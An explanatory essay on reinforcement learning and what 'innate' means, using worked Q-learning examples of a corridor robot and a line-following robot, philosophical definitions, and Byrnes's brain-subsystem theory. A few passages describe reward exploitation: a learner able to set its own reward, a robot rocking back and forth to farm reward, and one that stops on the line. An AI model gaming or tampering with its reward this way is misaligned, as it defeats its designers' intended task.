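# Reward and innateness: how a built-in reward can make learned behaviour look inborn

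## Reinforcement learning and the meanings of "innate"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the system receives after it acts. The field took much of its vocabulary from the study of animal learning, and it bears on a question older than computers, which is whether an animal learned a skill or had it from the start.

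Suppose two small robots follow a black line across a white floor equally well. An engineer programmed the first with steering rules, such as turning left when the line drifts to the left. The second robot's engineer gave it no steering rules, only a reward for every moment it spent on the line and a procedure for getting more reward. It blundered about at first, but learned to steer just as the programmed robot does. A visitor who arrives after the training can't tell the robots apart by their steering, and may well call both skills inborn. This is false of the trained robot, which had to learn to steer, but it is close to something true, because the robot's reward was in place before it made its first turn. Explaining the visitor's mistake exactly requires some terms from reinforcement learning and careful use of the word "innate".

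### The basic terms

Barto's *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (2012) traces the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms to the "Law of Effect", which the psychologist Edward Thorndike published in 1911. Under this law, the tendency to produce an action grows stronger when a satisfying result follows it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the more abstract modern framework, usually a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function and a discount factor.

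A cleaning robot in a corridor can illustrate all of these. The corridor has two floor tiles, Far and Near, and a charging dock just beyond Near, at the right-hand end.

A *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the tile the robot is on. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, here moving left or right. The *reward* is the number the robot receives after the move, 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for anything else. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state. "Go right on both tiles" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". Barto compares the simplest policies to the stimulus–response rules of animal psychology.

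The robot's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time, and that total needs a definition. The *discounted return* adds up future rewards but counts later ones for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next move, r₂ is the reward for the move after it, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, reaching the dock is worth 1 on the next move, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a γ below 1 also keeps the return finite in a task with no end, where the plain sum of rewards could grow without limit. With γ still at 0.9, a line-follower that earned 1 at every step forever would have a return of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

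The last term is the *value function*, the learner's estimate of the return still to come. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes two forms of it: the value of being in a state, and the value of taking a particular action in a state and following the policy from then on, written Q. Value differs from reward, though the two are easily confused. The cleaning robot never earns a reward for moving right from Far, because the move ends on Near and not at the dock. But the move has a value of 0.9 for a robot that will go on to the dock. The set-up of the problem fixes the reward, while the learner has to work out the value and can get it wrong.

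### The Q-learning update

Q-learning is a classic algorithm for working values out. The learner keeps a table with one number for every pair of state and action, and after each move it corrects one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s is the state the learner was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the state it ended up in. Q(s,a) on the right of the arrow is the old estimate, and the arrow means that the result replaces it. The term max Q(s′,a′) is the largest number now in the table for any action a′ open to the learner in s′, so it is the learner's current guess at the best it can do from there. Multiplying by γ discounts that guess by one step. The sum r + γ max Q(s′,a′) is a new estimate that combines one step of real experience with an old guess about the rest. Subtracting the old estimate from it gives the error, and the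 learning rate α (alpha) sets how much of the error to correct. The estimate stays the same when α = 0, and the new estimate fully replaces the old one when α = 1.

Suppose the cleaning robot's entries all start at zero, with α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, and that on its first run it happens to go right twice. The move from Far to Near brings no reward and leads to a tile whose entries are all zero, so Q(Far, right) stays at 0. The move from Near to the dock brings a reward of 1 and ends the run, so Q(Near, right) rises to 0.5. On a second run by the same route, the move from Far still brings no reward, but it now leads to a tile with an entry of 0.5, so Q(Far, right) becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Q(Near, right) rises to 0.75. After a third run the two entries are 0.45 and 0.875, and with more runs they approach 0.9 and 1. The effect of the dock's reward spreads back one tile per run, so it raises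 the entry for moving right from Far even though that move never brings a reward itself.

If the robot now picks the action with the highest entry on each tile, it moves right. The table contained no such preference before the first run, and the formula has no term for docks or corridors.

The robot did have to stumble on the dock. If it had only ever moved left, every entry would still be zero. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the algorithm's table converges on the best possible values provided the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, a result that *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) restates. Where chance affects the outcomes, α must also shrink over time at a suitable rate. No real robot or animal tries every action infinitely often, so the theorem describes learning in the limit and doesn't guarantee that any particular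 learner will reach those values.

### Five things "innate" can mean

Alfred Russel Wallace, co-discoverer of natural selection, wrote in 1891 that instinct, if it means anything, means "the capacity to perform some complex act without teaching or experience". He found no evidence of it in birds' nests, which others considered the best example. His definition did not gain enough acceptance to settle the word's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) reproduces a list of conflicting views that the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan drew up in 1895. Some authorities on the list count individually acquired habits as instincts, while others exclude them. Darwin places instinct at its minimum in human beings, and William James places it at its maximum.

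Mameli and Bateson (2006), in *Innateness and the sciences*, examined 26 candidate definitions of "innate" and found problems with all of them. They argue that scientists assume a trait that is innate in one sense is also innate in the others, though nobody has checked. This concerns them more than the word's vagueness. Five of those meanings matter for the two robots.

The most literal meaning of "innate" is "present at birth", but this definition is both too broad and too narrow. It includes things a baby learned in the womb, and it excludes much sexual and parental behaviour that people readily call innate but that appears only in adulthood.

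Others use "innate" to mean universal in a species. A trait can be universal because members of the species share genes, or because they all learn from similar experiences. In many bird species, for example, every normal adult sings the species' song because it learned the song by listening to other birds.

"Innate" can also mean that natural selection shaped the trait. If a behaviour helps an animal survive and breed, the genes that contribute to it can spread whether or not the animal has to learn it, a point that Mameli and Bateson credit to the psychologist Daniel Lehrman. People nonetheless infer that an adaptation must be innate, and from there that it does not depend on learning. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* rightly calls this chain of inference highly unreliable.

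Another idea is that innate traits are hard to alter. The philosopher André Ariew gave this idea its best-known form, using the biologist Conrad Waddington's notion of canalisation. Development is canalised when it reaches the same result despite differences in the conditions along the way. For Ariew, a trait is innate to the extent that its development is insensitive to some range of environments. This definition has the advantages of allowing for degrees and being testable by varying the environment. But whether a trait counts as innate then depends on which variations one includes. Mameli and Bateson point out that the growth of human limbs is, as far as anyone knows, unaffected by how much television the mother watches in pregnancy but badly affected by thalidomide. They propose a tighter version, in which evolution must have produced a mechanism that protects the trait against particular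 disturbances. Even this version counts some learned traits as innate. Many young birds, for example, learn to recognise their parents by imprinting, and the recognition then resists later experience. Being hard to prevent is also different from being hard to change afterwards. The human smile appears reliably in the fifth or sixth week of life, but social life then modifies it a great deal.

The remaining sense is Wallace's, in which a trait is innate if the creature acquired it without learning. The standard objection is that there is no agreed definition of learning. It might be hypothesis testing, conditioning, or any change in the brain caused by the senses, and the same trait can count as learned on one of these views and unlearned on another. The philosopher Richard Samuels tried to avoid this problem by calling a trait innate when it is "psychologically primitive", meaning that psychology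 has no explanation of how it was acquired, and when it also results from normal development. The second condition excludes cases like a personality change after a brain injury, which is unlearned but which no one would call innate.

Samuels's account makes innateness depend on the boundary between psychology and its neighbours, which seems a poor choice. As Ritchie observes in *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?*, if learning turned out to need an explanation in terms of neurons rather than psychology, whatever people learned would become innate by Samuels's definition. The problem is more pressing with robots. A few lines of arithmetic fully explain how the cleaning robot's table filled up, and one should not have to decide whether arithmetic is a kind of psychology before saying that the robot learned.

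Ritchie instead keeps the definition of "innate" as "not learned", but argues that it doesn't need a complete theory of learning if we can state conditions that any learning must meet. He offers two. The process must receive inputs caused by the environment, and it must follow some rule for generalising from the information in them. In many mammals, spontaneous bursts of activity in the retina fine-tune the wiring of the visual system early in development. That process follows a recognisable learning rule, but its inputs come from inside the animal, so Ritchie does not count it as learning. Q-learning meets both conditions, because the corridor determines which state follows each move and the update is a rule of conditioning, one of the kinds Ritchie lists.

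Some cases remain hard to classify. Mallard ducklings recognise the adult call of their species better if they have heard their own, rather different, calls from inside the egg, and it is unclear whether that experience teaches them anything or only helps their hearing develop. Ritchie also has to deal with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's imaginary pill, which gives whoever swallows it a command of Latin. (The equivalent for a robot would be a software update that installs line-following halfway through its working life.) The Latin is unlearned but hardly innate. Ritchie answers that "innate" marks a contrast between what a creature learns and what its learning starts from, and that the pill belongs to neither category. This restricts the use of the word more than it solves the problem, but the restriction is harmless where learning and the original design are the only two candidates, as with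 the line-followers.

The osprey, a bird of prey that snatches live fish from the surface of the water with its talons, shows most clearly how a behaviour can be innate in some of the five senses but not in others. Mameli and Bateson classify its fishing skill as typical of the species, as reliably appearing at a particular stage of life, and as an adaptation. Yet the skill is absent at hatching and appears only after what they describe as a long and complicated process of learning. They cite no study of ospreys for this, and their account of how the skill evolved is explicitly a supposition. In it, a mutation that "allows or motivates" the birds to learn to fish spreads because fishing benefits them. Even if the details about ospreys are wrong, the story is coherent, which is enough to show that the same behaviour can be universal, selected for and learned.

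The trained line-follower's skill can count as innate in more senses than the osprey's. If a factory makes thousands of these robots with the same reward, they will all learn to follow lines. They will have the skill because a designer intended it, and it may well develop on floors of many colours and with lines of many shapes, which gives it a fair claim to be innate on Ariew's account. If the robots practise before the factory ships them, they will even have the skill when they reach the customer. Of the five senses, only "acquired without learning" reliably distinguishes the programmed robot's steering from the trained robot's.

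From here on, "innate" has only that sense. The psychologist Gary Marcus uses the word the same way in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018), which discusses what AI systems need to have built in. He adds that mechanisms for learning can themselves be innate, as they are in the trained robot. Its reward and its procedure for getting more of that reward were both present before any learning took place. Its steering was learned, though it may look inborn, and this appearance is called *apparent innateness*. Whether controlling a living animal's experience from birth can distinguish apparent from actual innateness is disputed, and the answer depends on what exactly one takes the built-in part to be.

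## The reward generator and the generic learner

In the trained line-follower, one part of the robot produces the reward and another learns how to get more of it. The *reward generator* turns events into a reward number. Here it could be a light sensor under the chassis and a line of code that outputs 1 when the floor below is dark and 0 when it is white. The *generic learner* is a learning system, such as Q-learning, that changes its behaviour to get more reward and has no content specific to the behaviour being learned.

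The reward generator is a function R that takes the state s, the action a and the next state s′, and returns a number r = R(s, a, s′). The learner produces a policy from a stream of states, actions and values of r, without ever receiving R itself.

A learner is generic relative to a particular behaviour. A learner with built-in knowledge of how its battery drains still counts as generic with respect to line-following. Perhaps no working learner is free of helpful built-in content, but the definition at least specifies which content matters.

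Barto calls the source of reward a "critic" rather than a "teacher", because in machine learning a teacher supplies the correct action while a critic only scores the action taken. When the line-follower drifts off to the left, its reward drops to 0, but that score doesn't include the correction, which is to turn right. The robot has to find it by trying different actions.

### Where the agent ends

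In reinforcement learning, an agent sends actions to an environment and gets states and rewards back. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, in its chapter on *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, usually places the boundary between the two inside the body rather than at its surface. A robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment, as do an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. Rewards also count as external to the agent, although the body presumably computes them, so a rat's reward need not be something outside its body, such as a food pellet. The general rule is that whatever the agent cannot change at will is part of its environment. Reward has to fall under that rule because a learner that could set its own reward would give itself the maximum whatever it did, and its behaviour would never improve.

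Barto redraws the diagram to make this explicit, dividing the environment into an external part, outside the animal or robot, and an internal part, which contains the critic. In an animal, the critic is part of the nervous system. The learner's "actions" need not be movements and could include releasing a hormone. Barto also borrows the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz's distinction between rewards, which are objects or events that bring an animal back for more, and reward signals, which certain neurons produce. A pat on the head is a reward, but the number r corresponds to the reward signal, which always arises inside the animal. A drink of water can trigger the signal when the animal is thirsty, and a memory can trigger it without any outside event.

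The textbook's "agent" is only the learner, while the robot or animal consists of a learner, a reward generator and a body. In artificial systems, most of the reward generator can be outside the robot, as when a person supplies the reward with a radio button. The argument about innateness concerns reward generators that are fixed before learning starts, and those usually come with the body.

Curt Welch described the same separation in an internet newsgroup. Venzke (2010), in *What is the main problem with learning in AI?*, had asked the group how to motivate an AI to learn without programming it precisely. Welch answered that one builds the hardware that generates the reward signal. Anyone who puts reinforcement learning into a robot has to build that hardware too, he wrote, but it is "conceptually outside" the learning module, which receives the reward from its environment. He added that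 learning lets an engineer build in a goal instead of behaviour. Welch also held that reinforcement learning is the only important kind of learning for AI, but the separation doesn't depend on that much bigger claim.

The boundary between the learner and its environment depends partly on how we describe the system. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the line between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control and understanding grow. A robot that has learned to control its arm might treat "grasp the cup" as a single action, where before it had to treat the arm as another object in its environment. This moves the learner's boundary outwards, but the reward generator stays outside it as long as the robot can't rewrite its reward.

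### The swap test

If the reward generator and the generic learner are separate, an engineer should be able to replace either one without changing the other, and replacing the reward generator should have a different effect from replacing the learner. The engineer has to make the replacement before training, because a trained robot keeps its old habits until new experience overwrites them.

Suppose the cleaning robot's reward for reaching the dock changes from 1 to −1 and everything else stays the same, including α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9. After one run to the right, Q(Near, right) is −0.5, and after two more it is −0.875. Q(Near, left) is still 0, so a robot that picks the higher entry now turns back when it gets to Near. On Far it has no preference, because the update uses the best entry on Near, which is 0. The robot now avoids the dock it used to seek, although the learner's code has not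 changed.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, makes the point with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. A reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing makes the program better at winning, and reversing the signs would make it better at losing. If the first version became superhuman at Reversi, the reversed one would become superhuman at "Anti-Reversi", a different game. Byrnes reports no training run of the reversed version, but the prediction follows from how such programs work.

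With the original reward restored, a cruder learner could find the same policy as Q-learning. Two tiles and two actions allow only four fixed policies. The learner could try each for ten moves, starting from Far, and keep the one that earned the most. Only "go right on both tiles" reaches the dock, so the learner would keep that policy without estimating any values.

Changing the reward should therefore change what the robot learns to do, while changing the learner should change how fast it learns, what mistakes it makes along the way and whether it succeeds at all. If a behaviour appears whatever the reward, the reward did not produce it. The programmed line-follower is an example, because its engineer could attach any reward to it without changing how it steers.

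Changing the learner can change the behaviour, because different learners can settle on different policies that earn the same reward. A weak learner may find none of them. The test works best when the reward clearly favours one behaviour and both learners are good enough to find it.

Comparing animal species only roughly approximates swapping the reward while keeping the learner the same. The Asterisk essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* argues that people learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their brains reward different things, while the learning parts of the two brains have largely the same structure. That may well be right, but squirrels and people also differ in their bodies, senses and social environments, so comparing them cannot show that the difference in behaviour comes from the reward.

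### Hard cases

A learned value function looks like a reward generator because it also produces numbers that strengthen actions. Barto calls one version of it an "adaptive critic". The backgammon program TD-Gammon used its value function to credit a good early move immediately, long before it won the game. But the value function still belongs to the learner, because it comes from experience, and a different reward would have led to different values. The equivalent in animals is a secondary reinforcer, a stimulus that works as a reward because it has repeatedly come before food or some other primary reward. It usually stops working as a reward unless the pairing is occasionally renewed. An observer who missed the pairing could easily mistake the stimulus for a built-in reward.

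A pain reflex that pulls a hand off a stove belongs to neither the reward generator nor the learner. It is a small built-in skill, because it needs no practice and sends no number to the learner. The reflex is part of the learner's environment, since it moves the hand without the learner selecting an action. But the same burn may also cause the reward generator to send the learner a strongly negative signal, which teaches the person to keep away from stoves.

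Whether a sensor tuned to one feature belongs only to the reward generator depends on where its output goes. The light sensor under the line-follower is part of the reward generator if it feeds only the reward calculation. If it also supplies the learner's state, the engineer has given the learner a ready-made division of the world into "line" and "not line", which is some of the content a generic learner is supposed to lack. Daryl McCullough objected to Welch in Venzke's thread that every learner needs some initial way of categorising situations, and that it can't have learned this. A well-chosen sensor still helps the learner even if the diagram follows the textbook convention of counting sensors as part of the environment.

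Hunger is an input to the reward generator, so it can change the reward without changing the rule that computes it. Barto splits the state into an internal component, such as blood sugar, and an external one, such as the food in view, and lets the reward depend on both. In a simple version, the reward for a mouthful is the food's appeal multiplied by the animal's hunger. Food with an appeal of 1 then yields a reward of 0.9 for a very hungry rat and 0.1 for a nearly full one.

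Real hunger does more than that, though. In a 1971 experiment that Barto describes, Mollenauer trained rats to run down an alley for food. Rats that were hungry during training ran faster than rats that were not. Another group trained while hungry and then ran after being fed, and these rats slowed down at once. A learner with a simple table of values would have slowed down only after eating in the alley on a full stomach, finding the food less rewarding and correcting its entries. The rats slowed down without this experience, so hunger must also have affected their behaviour more directly. It could have changed how they used what they had already learned, which would make hunger an input to both the reward generator and the learner.

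The reward generator is hardest to separate from the learner when the reward is for curiosity. Suppose a robot gets a bonus equal to the error in its prediction of what it will see next, and each visit to a room halves that error. If the bonus is 1 on the first visit, it is 0.5 on the second and 0.25 on the third. The rule for calculating the bonus is fixed and belongs to the reward generator, but the predictions belong to the learner. If an engineer installs a learner that predicts better, the rewards change even though the rule hasn't, so the swap test can't fully separate the two parts.

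Barto nevertheless treats such bonuses as part of the primary reward, and the animal evidence gives him some support. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little chance to associate exploring with food or comfort. Unlike a secondary reinforcer, the chance to explore also keeps its power to motivate without renewed pairing. Barto also warns against confusing curiosity with the way many learning algorithms correct themselves when a prediction fails, which happens entirely within the learner. Curiosity in this sense requires the creature to work to be surprised.

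### Why this is not behaviourism

In his newsgroup reply, Welch described reinforcement learning as basically the same as operant conditioning, which the behaviourist B. F. Skinner studied. The comparison is fair for the learner, but if the reward generator is inside the creature, it wrongly suggests that somebody outside hands out the rewards and can shape the creature as they please. A trainer who gives a hungry pigeon grain for pecking a key decides when the grain arrives, but she doesn't decide that the pigeon finds grain rewarding, and she could not make gravel rewarding by handing it out.

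Byrnes applies this to children in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*. He accepts that people acquire their goals and preferences by reinforcement learning during their lives, but denies that parents therefore determine them. In his illustrative figures, a parent's praise comes a few times a day, often for the wrong thing, and the child may not like it. If the child finds defiant thoughts rewarding in themselves, that reward might come 3,000 times a day, always for the defiant thought itself. Learning also continues after childhood, so people can replace habits that were rewarded around their parents with habits that are rewarded elsewhere.

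Byrnes also claims that people's reward functions differ in heritable ways, and that these differences are a major reason why adult personalities are heritable. But according to a comment under his essay, someone born small and weak has more to fear from aggressive people, and could learn to be more anxious than others with exactly the same reward function. Heritable behaviour is therefore compatible with a heritable difference in reward, but doesn't prove that there is one.

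Not every behaviourist thought that reward is controlled from outside the animal. Clark Hull, whose theories Barto reviews, held that relieving a bodily need acts as a primary reward, which places the source of reward inside the animal. The outside-control view is partly true of machines, since an engineer can set a robot's reward at will before training, although a visitor who meets the finished robot cannot.

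### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes has also proposed where the two parts might be in the human brain. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90% of the volume and consists mainly of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it supplies the reward signals.

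Byrnes says a brain region is "learning from scratch" if its outputs are no more useful to the animal than chance until the region has learned something in the animal's lifetime. The genes still specify the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates, so the region is not a blank slate. He would accept even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex, so his learner can be much more specialised than the word "generic" suggests.

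The Steering Subsystem also differs somewhat from the reward generator, because it runs reflexes and other built-in skills too. In mice, for instance, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects straight to one that makes the mouse run. The subsystem isn't entirely fixed, either. A circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it wins, which Byrnes compares to a counter in a computer program. A built-in reward generator could contain a few such counters without becoming a general learner.

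Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song sounds good but has no instructions for producing one, so a learner has to find the song by trial and error. He says that we would "naturally and correctly" call the resulting behaviour innate. If "innate" means "acquired without learning", that repeats the visitor's mistake, because the bird learns to sing and only its standard for judging songs is innate. In real songbirds, according to Asterisk, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a young bird's notes match its memory of an older bird's song, so the standard is partly learned too.

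Byrnes offers four kinds of evidence for his division. He is most persuaded by having spent years explaining facts about the brain on this assumption without getting stuck. Outsiders can't give this much weight, since a flexible enough theory would rarely leave him stuck even if it were wrong.

Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and that this control develops slowly over the first year and beyond. If so, anything useful that a newborn does must come from elsewhere in the brain. But Byrnes admits that the behaviour of newborns is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, or just stick out their tongues at anything interesting, including flashing lights. Babies may also have learned things in the womb, and by three months they have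 had about 4 million waking seconds to learn in.

He also argues from the similarity of different areas of the cortex. If vision, language and planning all run on roughly the same algorithm, the areas presumably came to differ by learning from different inputs. This inference is reasonable, but it is disputed whether they do share an algorithm.

The most specific argument concerns the cerebellum's granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many combinations before passing them on. An adult has about 50 billion of them, and Byrnes doubts that a genome holding less than a gigabyte of information could specify every connection. If the fine wiring is random, the cells that receive the mixed signals must learn to use them. Fruit flies have a comparable structure, and its wiring differs even between genetically identical flies. This is a good case for learning in those circuits, but a much weaker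 one for regions without such a layer.

The Asterisk essay also cites a 2023 finding by Fei Chen and colleagues that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that evolution put species-specific detail there. But the variety of cell types doesn't show what the cells do, and some of it may serve breathing or temperature control rather than reward. The essay supports Byrnes's theory but says its details are far from validated.

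Many researchers would reject this division. Byrnes names the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think the mind contains specialised modules shaped by natural selection and would probably deny that the cortex starts out useless. Others speak of "evolutionary pretraining", in which the cortex begins life with useful behaviour and then refines it. Byrnes allows for minor exceptions, and in 2024 he moved the pallidum out of the learning part. There may also be no moment when the brain is fully built but learning has yet to begin, because genes are still building the brain while activity is already adjusting its connections.

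Byrnes conceded, in reply to a reader, that whether the brain does reinforcement learning at all is also controversial. He thinks much of the dispute is over how broadly to define the term. The brain doesn't do reinforcement learning if the term covers only the algorithms that machine learning researchers now publish under that name, but the case is much easier to make if anything resembling Thorndike's Law of Effect qualifies.

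Apparent innateness needs only the broad definition, not Byrnes's anatomy. Even if Pinker is right that the cortex is full of built-in modules, an animal could still learn a particular skill from a reward that was in place before the learning began, and that skill could look inborn. This holds wherever in the brain the reward comes from and however much else is built in, provided that nothing built into the learner already contained the skill.

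## A line-following robot with only its reward built in

A line-following robot with three sensors and three actions is small enough that we can check every number in its learner to see whether any of the skill was there before training.

### The robot and its table

The robot has a row of three light sensors under its front edge. After each move, the black line is under the left sensor (state L), the centre sensor (C) or the right sensor (R). If the line is under none of them, the robot has lost it and the run ends. The robot can turn left, go straight or turn right, and each action moves it slightly forward.

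Turning left swings the sensors to the left, so a line that was under the centre sensor ends up under the right one. From C, a left turn therefore leads to R, a right turn leads to L, and going straight keeps the line in the centre. From L, a left turn brings the line back to the centre, going straight leaves it where it is, and a right turn loses it. The same is true from R with left and right swapped.

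The reward is 1 when a move ends with the line under the centre sensor, and 0 otherwise. The robot uses the same Q-learning algorithm as the cleaning robot, again with γ at 0.9 and α at 0.5. All nine entries in its table are initially 0, so the robot starts with no preference for turning towards the line over turning away from it.

Suppose the first run starts at L. The robot picks an action at random, turns right and loses the line, which leaves the entry for that move at 0. The engineer puts it back at L, and this time it happens to turn left. The move ends at C and earns 1. The entries for C are all still 0, so Q(L, left) rises to 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.5. If the robot then goes straight, it earns another 1, and Q(C, straight) also rises to 0.5. If it goes straight again, the best entry for C is now 0.5, and the update gives

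0.5 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5) = 0.975

Each further repeat closes 5% of the gap between this entry and 10, which is the return of a robot that earns 1 at every step forever. The entry passes 5 on the fourteenth move and reaches 9.94 on the hundredth. Once the robot has tried every action often enough, the whole table settles at these values:

| Position of the line | Turn left | Go straight | Turn right |
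|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor (L) | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Centre sensor (C) | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Right sensor (R) | 0 | 9 | 10 |

Turning left from C earns no immediate reward, but the robot can turn back on the next move and earn 1 at every step from then on, so the entry is 0.9 × 10, or 9. Losing the line has a value of 0 because there is no reward after the run ends.

If the robot takes the action with the highest entry in each row, it turns left when the line is on the left, goes straight when the line is in the centre and turns right when the line is on the right. An engineer would have written the same three rules into the programmed robot, but the trained robot started without any of them.

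A robot that always took the highest entry might never get this far. If its first run started at C and it happened to go straight, the entry for going straight from C would be the only one above 0, and the robot would go straight for as long as the line did. It would look like a perfect line-follower until the first bend, where none of its entries would favour the correct turn. The robot therefore has to make a random move now and then, say one move in ten. Bends also help, because they push the line under the side sensors. If one straight move in five met a bend that left the line off centre, the final values from C would fall to about 8.3 for going straight and 7.6 for turning, but the best policy would be the same.

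The task is easy because the reward arrives immediately after the move that earned it. Even with γ at 0, so that the learner considers only the next reward, the learned values would end up at 1 for the three correct moves and 0 for the other six.

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose first that the engineer reverses the sign of the reward, as with the cleaning robot's dock, so that the robot receives −1 for arriving at C. The first move straight along the line now changes Q(C, straight) to −0.5. Both turns still have a value of 0, so the robot turns away and returns to C only through random moves. In the final table, the three moves that end at C have a value of −1 and the other six have a value of 0.

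Strictly, this robot avoids only having the line under its centre sensor, so it can drive along with the line under a side sensor without penalty. If the engineer instead gave −1 for a line under any sensor, the robot would learn to leave the line altogether, which takes two moves from C.

Welch gave a similar example in Venzke's newsgroup thread, with light in place of a line. A "robot rat" that gets more reward for more light would learn to stay in the light, or in the dark if its sensor were wired the other way round. The rat was hypothetical, but a lab exercise from Swarthmore's *CS91 Building Robots* has students run a learning program on a real robot with goals that include avoiding light.

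Next, suppose the engineer restores the reward but swaps the wires to the two motors, so that a command to turn left turns the robot right. If the swap happens before training, the robot learns just as well, but the "turn left" and "turn right" columns of its table change places. In *video of experiment*, the maker of one hobby line-follower describes the learner as treating the robot as a black box, since it receives the state and the reward and chooses actions without knowing what they do.

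If the wires are swapped after training, the robot has to unlearn some of its responses. The first time the line drifts under the left sensor, the robot commands a left turn, swings right and loses the line, and Q(L, left) drops from 10 to 5. Going straight now has the highest entry in that row, at 9, so on the next run the robot drives straight with the line off centre. Eventually it commands a right turn at random, which brings the line back to the centre and raises that entry from 0 to 5. A second such turn raises it to 7.5. Meanwhile, each straight move with the line off centre lowers the entry for going straight by 5%, so it falls to 7.3 after four moves. The right-turn command then has the highest entry, and the robot again steers correctly when the line is under the left sensor.

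The programmed robot never recovers, because it commands a left turn whenever the line is on the left and so drives off at the first drift. But a trained robot that had stopped making random moves would also fail to recover. Its entry for the right-turn command would stay at 0, while the other two entries would shrink towards 0 but stay above it, so the robot would never try a right turn, the only action that works.

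Recovering from swapped wires doesn't require a reward, either. *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors* describes a robot that starts with no information about what its motors do. The robot analyses the effects of its motor signals, builds models of those effects and uses the models to find and follow paths. Recovery is therefore a sign of learning, but not of learning from reward.

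Finally, suppose the engineer connects the motors properly and adds a fourth action, "stop". A robot that stops at C still has the line under its centre sensor after the move, so it earns 1. Standing on the line forever is worth 10, the same as driving along it. Which behaviour the robot settles on depends on which it tries first. If it settles on stopping, it may look broken, but it has learned its task perfectly.

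The engineer can fix this by giving the reward only when the robot also moves forward. Stopping at C then brings no immediate reward and has a value of 9, because the robot can still drive on afterwards, while going straight has a value of 10. In an online thread, Michaels's *the Fish and the Robot*, Welch recommends a reward of this type for a walking robot. He writes that a good critic rewards every forward motion in proportion to the distance and punishes every backward one. Without the punishment, a robot that can reverse could collect reward indefinitely by rocking back and forth. Welch contrasts this with a critic that gives a fixed reward when the robot crosses a finishing line. That critic also rewards progress, but the robot would have to reach the line by luck before it learned anything.

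### Line-followers that people have built

In *Autonomous Control of a Line Follower Robot Using a Q-Learning Controller*, Saadatmand, Azizi and colleagues (2020) trained the type of robot that students race in competitions. Their reward has one part for reducing the angle between the robot and the line, one for speed, and a deduction for any error that persists. The speed part is the average of the two motor speeds as a fraction of the maximum, so it is zero when the robot stands still and negative when it reverses.

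They trained the learner over 2,000 simulated runs and compared it with a proportional controller, a fixed rule that steers harder the further the line is from the centre. They also built the robot and ran the controllers on it. On a complicated track, the real robot's best score in five tries was 518.95 with the best learner and 516.32 with the fixed rule. The half-percent difference between these best scores is little evidence that the learner was better, but it shows that a learned skill and a programmed one can perform almost identically on a real floor.

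The other learners did less well. Two versions that could choose between only five combinations of motor speeds came within about 1% of the fixed rule in simulation, but scored about 16% below it on the real robot. Saadatmand and colleagues attribute the real robot's imperfect runs to slippery surfaces and motor noise. Their best learner also made fewer random moves as training went on, which keeps such moves from spoiling a trained robot's runs. But the worked example suggests that making fewer random moves would also slow the robot's recovery if someone swapped its wires later.

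Blankenship and Mishal, in *Experimenting With Machine Intelligence*, used a simpler learner and a simulated robot with five line sensors. When the robot meets a pattern of sensor readings that isn't in its memory, it tries one of six actions at random. It stores the action if the middle sensor then detects the line, or if the new readings match a pattern already in memory. The second condition lets the robot build a sequence of moves that ends on the line. The robot keeps a confidence score for each memory and discards a memory that stops working.

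Each of the six actions is a small step forward with a turn of 1, 3 or 6 degrees to one side. The article points out that these actions would work equally well for following a wall or finding a ball. The robot often becomes "reasonably adept" in about 30 seconds, and if the lines become thicker or thinner, it forgets the moves that no longer work and learns others. In different runs of the same program, some robots learn to stay centred on the line, while others keep to its left or right side. Robots given identical steering rules would be less likely to differ in this way.

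Some of this robot's behaviour is built in. A reflex turns it away from walls, and the program calls the learning routine only when a sensor detects a line. Blankenship and Mishal also tried replacing the two sharpest turns with longer ones, of up to 70 degrees, that stop as soon as any sensor detects the line. The robots learned much faster, but these turns already contain part of the skill. They give the robot a built-in way to search for the line, so it only has to learn when to use it.

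They also suggest saving the simulated robot's memory and loading it into a real one. The real robot would follow lines as soon as someone switched it on, so the skill would count as built in for that robot, even though the simulated one had learned it.

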